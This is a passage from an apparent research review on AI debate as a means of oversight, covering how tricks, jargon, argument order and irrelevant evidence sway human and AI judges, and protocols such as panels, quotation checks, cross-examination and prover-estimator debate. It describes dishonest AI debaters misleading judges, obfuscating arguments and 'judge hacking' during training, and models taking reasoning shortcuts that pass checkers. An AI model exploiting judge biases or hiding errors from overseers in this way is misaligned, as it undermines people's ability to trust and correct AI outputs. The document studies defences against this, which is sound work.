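Developers could give judges much more practice on debates with known answers. If tricks appeared equally often on both sides of these debates, judges could learn to ignore them. But if most tricks were on the wrong side, judges might learn to distrust anything vivid, including a picture that proved the correct answer. A debater in training would still gain by finding tricks that the practice debates did not contain.

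### Checklists

Liu and colleagues suggest that judges could rate each side's evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner, using scoring rubrics like those in competitive debating. Answering these narrower questions first is meant to keep a general feeling of ease from settling the verdict. Liu and colleagues base the proposal partly on Guthrie and colleagues, and report that such aids have made courtroom judges' decisions vary less from one judge to another.

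Judges' scores can vary less without becoming more accurate. If three judges all give the colonel's large pockets full marks as physical evidence, they agree with each other but accuse the wrong man. How easy an argument is to take in can also influence the answer to each item. A judge who finds jargon impressive may rate both the evidence and the logic highly because of it. The AI model that graded Liu and colleagues' debates used a rubric covering evidence and logic but still passed the debates with deliberate fallacies.

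A checklist that asks only whether each statement is correct would have a different weakness, because irrelevant statements can be true. A debate judge using it would pass the remark that macadamia trees are native to Australia. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines a similar case, in which AI models solve science problems correctly without doing the reasoning the problems were meant to test. For example, a model may find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it, when the problem called for mathematical analysis. Every step of such a solution can be correct. When a checker looked for errors in individual steps, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were shortcuts of this kind.

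A better checklist item, based on the definition of probative evidence, would be "Would I expect to see this just as often if the other answer were right?" The judge would answer yes for the photograph of the nuts and for their native country, and give both no weight. The judge would answer no for the fact that macadamias and peaches belong to different families. Asking the same question about the necklace story would lead the judge to give more weight to the dents in the carpet than to the colonel's pockets.

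The closest evidence for this approach comes from research on single explanations, in which Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon helped circular explanations less when readers faced a follow-up question the explanation could not answer. Nobody appears to have tested a checklist on judges of AI debates. Researchers could give a checklist to half the judges of Liu and colleagues' debates and measure whether the manipulations swayed those judges less.

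### When three judges are better than one

Judges on a panel can outvote each other's mistakes, though a vivid picture still affects each of them as much as if they were judging alone. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of debates, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. If the judges always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

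Real panels probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a trick fools every judge in a fifth of debates, and each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time in the rest. A single judge is again right 70% of the time overall. A panel of three is right 77% of the time, but even a panel of thousands could not exceed 80%.

Many tricks only make each judge somewhat more likely to err. The next table assumes that judges vote independently and that a trick used by the wrong side multiplies that side's odds of winning each vote by 1.45, roughly what Liu and colleagues estimated.

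| One judge, plain debate | One judge, with trick | Majority of three, plain debate | Majority of three, with trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 43% | 53% | 39% |
| 70% | 62% | 78% | 67% |
| 90% | 86% | 97% | 95% |

Voting moves accuracy further from 50% in whichever direction it already leans. A panel reduces the accuracy lost to vivid but irrelevant evidence from about 4 percentage points to 2 for the best judges, but increases it from 9 to 14 for judges who are nearly guessing, because the evidence makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

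Training debaters on a panel's verdicts would also change which tricks work. A debater would gain little from an irrelevant detail that sways one person in ten, because it would rarely change the majority, but would still win with one that sways nearly everyone.

### Panels that judged AI debates

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for research on judge hacking in debate. According to Carro and colleagues, they argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce it. They leave open how much weight to give confident judges, how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should confer, and whether people and AI models should serve together.

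In an early test of panels, Carro and colleagues combined verdicts that people had given separately, forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both increases were significant (*p* = .028).

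These increases measure the debate's effect on the groups, not the advantage of a panel over one judge. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, 58.6% of individual verdicts after the debate were right, so simple voting seems to have added about 4 percentage points and weighted voting about 7. The comparison is approximate because the groups included only two-thirds of those people. If the judges' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 62.8% of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. But with only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the match may be due to chance.

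The benefit of weighting votes by confidence is also uncertain, because its advantage over simple voting came from two groups out of 72. Weighting works only if confident judges are more often right. That was true in these debates but not in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where weighting could have given more influence to judges misled by the tricks. Before relying on confidence, a developer would need to check that confident judges are more often right in debates with known answers, including some that contain tricks.

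Weighted voting was much less accurate in the half of the groups where most members had started with a false general belief about the topic. After the debate, it gave the right answer in 44.4% of these groups, up from 19.4%, and in 86.1% of the other groups. Voting could not correct a group's answer while most of its members were still wrong. Choosing judges with different beliefs may therefore help more than adding judges who think alike.

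In one experiment, discussion after the debate did not make verdicts more accurate. Carro and colleagues put people in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, a net loss of one correct verdict among 127 people. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Other research has found that even one-minute discussions can improve a group's answers, so other kinds of discussion may still help.

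### AI judges

Irrelevant features also sway AI judges, though a photograph may not affect them as it does a person. Liu and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured longer responses even when the extra text did not improve them. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that as texts grew longer and more complex, a panel of AI models became less reliable at deciding whether sources supported them. A debater could win by exploiting either weakness.

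The order of the arguments can matter even more. Carro and colleagues showed AI judges each debate twice, once with the correct side's argument first and once with it second. The small model Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in a related test. Developers can easily run an AI judge in both orders and discard verdicts that change, but they can only test for preferences they know about.

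Debate also helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

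Among the AI judges, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were significant. All but the weakest model still ended up more accurate than people, probably because they already knew many of the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. We can therefore learn little from these results about questions that neither people nor the AI judge can answer. Newer models may also do better.

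An AI judge is limited by its own expertise. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, AI models missed shortcuts in problems that were too hard for them. The models also differed in strictness. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. The researchers used a majority vote because of these differences, but a majority can still miss a shortcut that none of the three models can spot.

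On some tasks, an AI judge is clearly better than none. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, had AI advocates debate questions about contracts. Adding an AI judge improved accuracy in all three of their set-ups, compared with using the advocates alone. However, they did not train the advocates to win over the judge, and AI judges have done worst when used in training. The judge hacking described earlier is one example. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, provides another, finding that when a model is trained on its own verdicts without known answers to check them against, those verdicts do not reliably track correctness.

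Adding copies of the same AI judge to a panel did little to improve accuracy in a study by Carro and colleagues. They instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic, then formed panels of three or seven. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three. Requiring three copies to agree after a discussion reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Outvoted judges changed sides 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority, so the copies mostly adopted whichever view was already more common.

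Discussion did help more varied panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone. Confidence did not help identify mistakes. In a related experiment, AI judges with a false belief reported an average confidence above 84 out of 100 but answered correctly less than a third of the time.

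### AI help for a human judge

Developers could also give the human judge an AI assistant. AISI asks whether people would trust themselves too much and ignore the assistant, or follow it uncritically. Experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues give reason to worry that people would defer too much. Recchia's freelancers also gained nothing from AI-generated questions meant to guide their research.

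Carro and colleagues had 105 people each read a debate and then discuss it with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain of three correct verdicts that was not statistically significant. The discussion resembled a second short debate, so it may have added little to what people had already read.

A more focused assistant could go through both cases and mark each item that would be equally likely if the other answer were right. This could help judges find the irrelevant material, which warnings don't do, and unlike the opposing debater, the assistant would not need to win. The idea is untested, and an assistant that knew less than the debaters might wrongly mark a decisive fact as irrelevant.

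Counting an AI model's verdict as a separate vote may work better than having the model advise the human judge. Carro and colleagues cite research in which mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed groups made up of only people or only models. Shi and colleagues found that people and a model often erred on different questions. Separate votes would preserve that difference, whereas a judge who takes the model's advice can also adopt its errors.

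A mixed panel of human and AI judges would help less if the same tricks worked on both. Liu and colleagues chose manipulated debates for their effect on AI models, and those debates also swayed people. A debater trained against a mixed panel would have a strong incentive to look for more tricks that work on both.

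## What changes to the debate format can do

Few judges can spot a trick, which limits what warnings and checklists can achieve. Developers could instead change the debate so that the trick never reaches the judge, or so that the opponent has a better chance of exposing it. Some changes are simple rules about pictures, length and turns, and researchers have tested a few of them. More ambitious proposals change the question the judge has to answer, but their support is mostly theoretical.

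### Plain text and equal length

A ban on images would stop decorative photographs, but debaters could still describe what a photograph would have shown. In Newman and colleagues' celebrity experiments, written details had about the same effect as the photographs.

A ban would also remove images that prove something. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles that they ran at OpenAI in 2019. (This is the AI researcher Elizabeth Barnes, not the trial consultant Jason Barnes.) One puzzle was about slinky toys. Videos clearly show how a slinky behaves, but the debaters could not easily find a convincing explanation. In a text-only debate, the honest side would lose its best evidence. A narrower rule could let debaters show an image only if they first state what would look different in it if the other answer were right.

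Equal word limits address the preference for longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues had AI debaters write about 100, 200 or 300 words, the AI judge favoured the longer arguments. They therefore asked for 100 words in later debates and rejected any draft outside 70 to 150. A debater can still pad an argument under a limit, but irrelevant details then leave less room for relevant evidence.

Tight word limits may also remove explanation that would help the judge. Of 16 human judges who gave Khan and colleagues feedback, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. The effect on accuracy seems small. In eight experiments with human judges, with arguments ranging from 80 to 350 words, accuracy after debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%. This is only a rough comparison because the questions being debated differed between experiments.

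### Who speaks when

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four AI models debated moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment shows a bias toward the second speaker but not how often that bias would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

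The human judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment seemed to favour the first speaker instead, so a developer cannot correct for the bias by assuming it always favours the same position. Having both debaters write at the same time is safer, because neither statement depends on the other, so the judge can read them in either order. In a turn-by-turn debate, swapping the order would put replies before the statements they answer.

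When debaters take their turns simultaneously, a developer can show half of the judges one order and half the other. Khan and colleagues found that human judges had little preference for either position in their simultaneous debates. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the answers, and was occasionally more than 98% confident both times. A developer who relied on the model's confidence would have missed those errors.

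A debater can answer a misleading detail only in the next round, so nobody can answer one that appears in the last round. Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to introduce new evidence in their final turns. A similar rule could forbid new pictures and anecdotes in the last round.

Adding rounds for everyone is a less promising way to allow more replies. Khan and colleagues tried debates of up to six rounds with AI judges. The strong judge became no more accurate with more rounds, and a weaker one became less accurate after the second round.

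An extra round may matter most when the judge has just switched answers. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching answers, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. That is only about eight verdicts, but a rule against stopping immediately after a switch would be easy to try. If a picture or an anecdote caused the switch, the opposing debater could then point that out.

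### Neutral paraphrase

A third AI model could rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain style before the judge reads them. The judge would no longer see which debater wrote more elegantly, used more jargon or put more words in bold.

Paraphrasing the debaters' arguments would counter some tricks better than others. Of the four manipulations that Liu and colleagues tested, it could remove jargon and might weaken anchoring by changing which reason gets the most emphasis. It would not remove the additional reason in a verbose argument. A faithful paraphrase would also keep every fallacy, and one that corrected the fallacies would help one debater argue. Paraphrasing also would not remove a true but irrelevant fact, such as "macadamia trees are native to Australia", because the fact is already stated plainly.

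The main risk of paraphrasing debaters' arguments is that the rewriting model changes their meaning. A technical term may look like jargon even though the argument depends on its exact definition. Each debater could check the paraphrase of its own argument before the judge sees it, but might then reject any version that was less persuasive. Training could also teach debaters to write arguments whose paraphrases sway the judge. Liu and colleagues released their 68 debates, so researchers could paraphrase them, show them to new judges and measure whether the 8.6-point shift gets smaller.

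### Quotations checked against a source

Khan and colleagues tested how much their quotation-checking software helped by comparing three kinds of debate before an AI judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue in their own words, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. It was more accurate when they could also quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Letting debaters use their own words helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

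This is the most direct evidence that limiting debaters' wording can help, though only for an AI judge. Khan and colleagues still allowed arguments in their main experiments, since people find bare quotations unnatural to read. Even so, 81% of the human judges who gave feedback said they relied mostly on the quotations.

Khan and colleagues examined every wrong verdict and sometimes found several causes for one. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. In 26%, the right answer was difficult to show by quotation, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Limiting debates to quotations would make these cases harder. Many important questions, such as whether a new experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it, also have no trusted text to quote from.

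### A few fact checks can make verdicts worse

A judge could also choose which statements to check. In 2026 a researcher tested this with AI judges and got a discouraging result. The debates were about three fictional worlds, each described in about a page of text. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with access to the descriptions, argued for opposite answers to 106 questions. They debated each question three times, for 318 debates in all.

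The judge could not read the description but could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements from the debate. This fact-checker answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". One judge was the same 70-billion-parameter model, and the other had 8 billion parameters.

| Fact checks allowed | Wrong verdicts, larger judge | Wrong verdicts, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
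| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

With two checks, the larger judge made about 30 mistakes instead of 6, which is hard to attribute to chance. The smaller judge's increase is less certain. The result for 20 checks does not show that many checks are better than none, because a judge who was wrong 1.9% of the time would average fewer than one mistake in 39 debates.

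The researcher then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without fact-checks but incorrectly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the fact-checker had wrongly rejected a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed", but the fact-checker answered "no". A more careful fact-checker could prevent many of these errors.

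In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the fact-checker confirmed the statement, the judge trusted that debater more. The larger judge made this mistake less often, and today's models are much stronger than either. But people may be vulnerable too, since Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident in wrong answers after checking the claims behind them.

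One possible remedy is to let the opponent comment on each check before the judge considers it. Another is to let each debater choose which of the other side's statements to check. An honest debater would pick the false statement that matters most, while a judge who knows little about the subject has to guess which statement to check.

### Letting the opponent challenge relevance

Barnes and colleagues wanted a format in which judges would choose the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Their early debates, in which people argued freely, missed that target even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or kept repeating the most compelling part of their case. Often they broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made statements that were individually true.

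The researchers' revised rules let the opponent challenge an argument's relevance as well as its truth:

1. Each debater supports a claim with two to four short statements.
2. The opponent may object to a statement, or to the way the statements support the claim.
3. The debater either concedes the objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or contests it.
4. The next round is only about one contested objection. The judge's verdict on the last round decides the whole debate.

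Suppose a debater argues that macadamias and peaches are related because both grow on trees and have a hard shell around the seed. The statements about the plants are true, so a fact check would help the wrong side. Under these rules, the opponent can object that walnuts and coconuts also fit the description but belong to other families. If the debater contests this, the judge only has to decide whether a hard shell shows that plants are closely related, instead of weighing both sides' whole cases.

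Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so strong evidence that one debater had tried to mislead them should decide the debate in the other's favor. Under this instruction, an irrelevant picture could hurt a debater more than it helps if the opponent can show that it was misleading.

Challenging everything would be impractical, because all of a debater's objections in a round had to fit into 250 characters. Arguments had the same limit, which left little room for decorative detail but also gave dishonest debaters another way to win.

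### Cross-examination

Debaters could rarely define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, and the dishonest ones exploited the ambiguity. One debate was about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over.

"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone displaces more water afterwards, but the water spills only if the total displacement increases, which it does not. The debater can say that the phrase meant the ice alone if the opponent disputes that displacement increases, then switch to the other meaning if the opponent disputes that water will spill. Honest debaters could explain the problem, but not reliably within the limit.

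Barnes and colleagues solved this by letting debaters question earlier copies of each other. Each copy dates from just after the debater made the statement, so it has no information about the rest of the debate, and the copies cannot communicate. The opponent asks the copies whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If they agree, the opponent attacks whichever step fails under that meaning. If they disagree, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. This is easy to arrange with AI debaters because a developer can restart a model from any earlier point. For human debaters, the researchers suggested having teammates leave the room.

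In theory, cross-examination expands the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which also includes problems whose proposed solutions take exponential time to check. The practical evidence is weaker. Barnes and colleagues call the method promising in several examples, but that is not a measured success rate.

An opponent could also use cross-examination to challenge irrelevant evidence, for example by asking what a photograph of macadamias shows about which plant family they belong to. If the other debater admits that it shows nothing, the opponent can quote the admission. Like other replies, this might have less effect on a judge to whom the claim simply feels right.

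### Splitting a question into smaller ones

When debaters contest an objection, they lead the judge to a narrow question, and most theoretical work on debate relies on the same idea. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single step, then to a software library, and then to which version of that library the company uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

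Smaller questions should also make judges harder to sway. In the earlier model, a trick worth 0.5 standard deviations lowered the accuracy of a judge with a discrimination of 0.3 by about 14 percentage points. If narrowing the question raised discrimination to 3, the same trick would lower accuracy only from 98% to 96%. Splitting a question can therefore protect against a mild bias that affects every answer, such as a preference for easy wording, as long as the final questions are clear.

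That protection weakens if the conclusion depends on many human answers. If ten answers all had to be right and the errors were independent, the same trick would lower the chance of a correct conclusion from about 84% to 67%. Debate avoids most of this loss by having the judge decide only one of the small questions.

Splitting helps less with rare but serious errors. Debaters choose where to take the argument, so a dishonest one can steer it towards the few questions that people reliably get wrong. Splitting also doesn't help with disputes that never narrow to a point a judge can check.

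### Prover-estimator debate

A dishonest debater can also make an obfuscated argument, which splits a question so that nobody can find the mistake. Suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes, and a debater claims that *x* is itself prime. A fast test shows that it isn't. But the debater divides the numbers below *x* into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of *x*. At least one of these claims must be false, and the opponent has no practical way to find out which.

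In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the opponent does not have to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

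In the last round, the prover's reward is *a*(*h* − *p*), where *p* is the estimate and *h* is the human answer, 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover sets *a* to +1 if it judges the estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use a similar reward, based on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

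Suppose one of five claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each an 80% chance of being true. A prover who picks one at random and says "too high" gains 0.8 one time in five and loses 0.2 otherwise. This averages to zero, so hiding the mistake earns nothing. If all five claims are true and the prover knows it, saying "too low" earns 0.2 every time.

The estimator could also reject good arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many true claims. The protocol is therefore useful only for arguments in which small doubts about the parts cast only small doubt on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong whenever each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. When two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion "most studies find that it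 works" has a *ρ* of 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 100. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the 2026 version corrects this.

The corrected theorem does not protect against biased judges, because it treats human answers as the truth. If easy wording leads people to accept a false claim in the last round, a prover gains by anticipating that mistake, and the estimator must learn to predict it. The paper leaves systematic human error to future work.

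Stability could limit the damage from rare mistakes. Suppose each human answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong and *ρ* is 4. The conclusion one level up then has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, and the one above that at most 16%. But if a widespread bias made each answer wrong 9% of the time, those limits would rise to 36% and 144%, and a limit above 100% guarantees nothing. Stability also gives no protection if people are certain to misjudge a particular claim.

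The protocol also does not catch a debater who changes the meaning of a term between claims. UK AISI points out that cross-examination does, and hopes that researchers can combine it with the protocol.

### Letting one debater override some human answers

UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest things to secure in debate. Random mistakes should average out during training, but mistakes from shared biases or emotions will not. One of AISI's suggestions is to let debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge.

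Geoffrey Irving developed this idea in a 2025 post for UK AISI. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may change the human answers to at most a fraction *ε* of the possible questions however he likes. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would survive errors in any set of answers up to that fraction.

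For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely questions and *ε* is 2%, so Bob can override two answers. Alice offers five points in support of her claim and asks a person whether each is sound. In most of these cases, she needs the person to answer that at least three of the five are sound.

| Alice's argument | Points people accept | Points left after Bob's overrides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
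| True claim, five sound points | 5 | 3 | Alice wins, correctly |
| True claim, but all five points are essential | 5 | 3 | Alice loses, wrongly |
| False claim, two sound points, people misjudge two others | 4 | 2 | Alice loses, correctly |
| False claim, two sound points, people misjudge the other three | 5 | 3 | Alice wins, wrongly |

The second case shows the drawback: Bob can defeat a correct argument if it has no spare support. In the last case, people make three errors, which is more than the protocol assumes.

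The protocol is designed for rare errors. A preference for easy wording might affect every answer, but it changes the verdict only on close questions. On a clear question, most people would still answer correctly, and asking several of them would show this. Bob would need an override for each question close enough for the wording to change the verdict. If there were nine in 100, he would need nine overrides, and Alice would need at least 19 sound points to be sure of keeping a majority. Splitting questions until few are close would reduce the number of overrides he needs, so the two methods could work together.

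The fraction also depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, and trained debaters might still lead most debates to that 1%. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions debaters raise but may not know the normal range.

Bob also cannot write down every answer he would override. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, asking it about each question separately, and testing it on a sample to check that it doesn't override too many answers. Bob would then have to work out a great deal in advance.

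In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure *ε* when many of the questions have no known answers. He also worried that the questions relevant to any one debate might be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could override every answer that matters.

Irving replied to the first point that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with more time. Comparing those with ordinary answers gives some idea of *ε*, if developers know which range of questions to test. Otherwise, they could raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets *ε* by what keeps the system useful and not by what is safe.

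Errors caused by presentation are easier to measure than most, because researchers can ask people the same question in two versions. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, moving the manipulation from one side to the other changed the share of verdicts for Side A by 17 points, so at least 8.6% of the verdicts, averaged over the two versions, must have been wrong. This is only a minimum, since the method misses every error that both versions share. The judges were actually wrong about 48% of the time.
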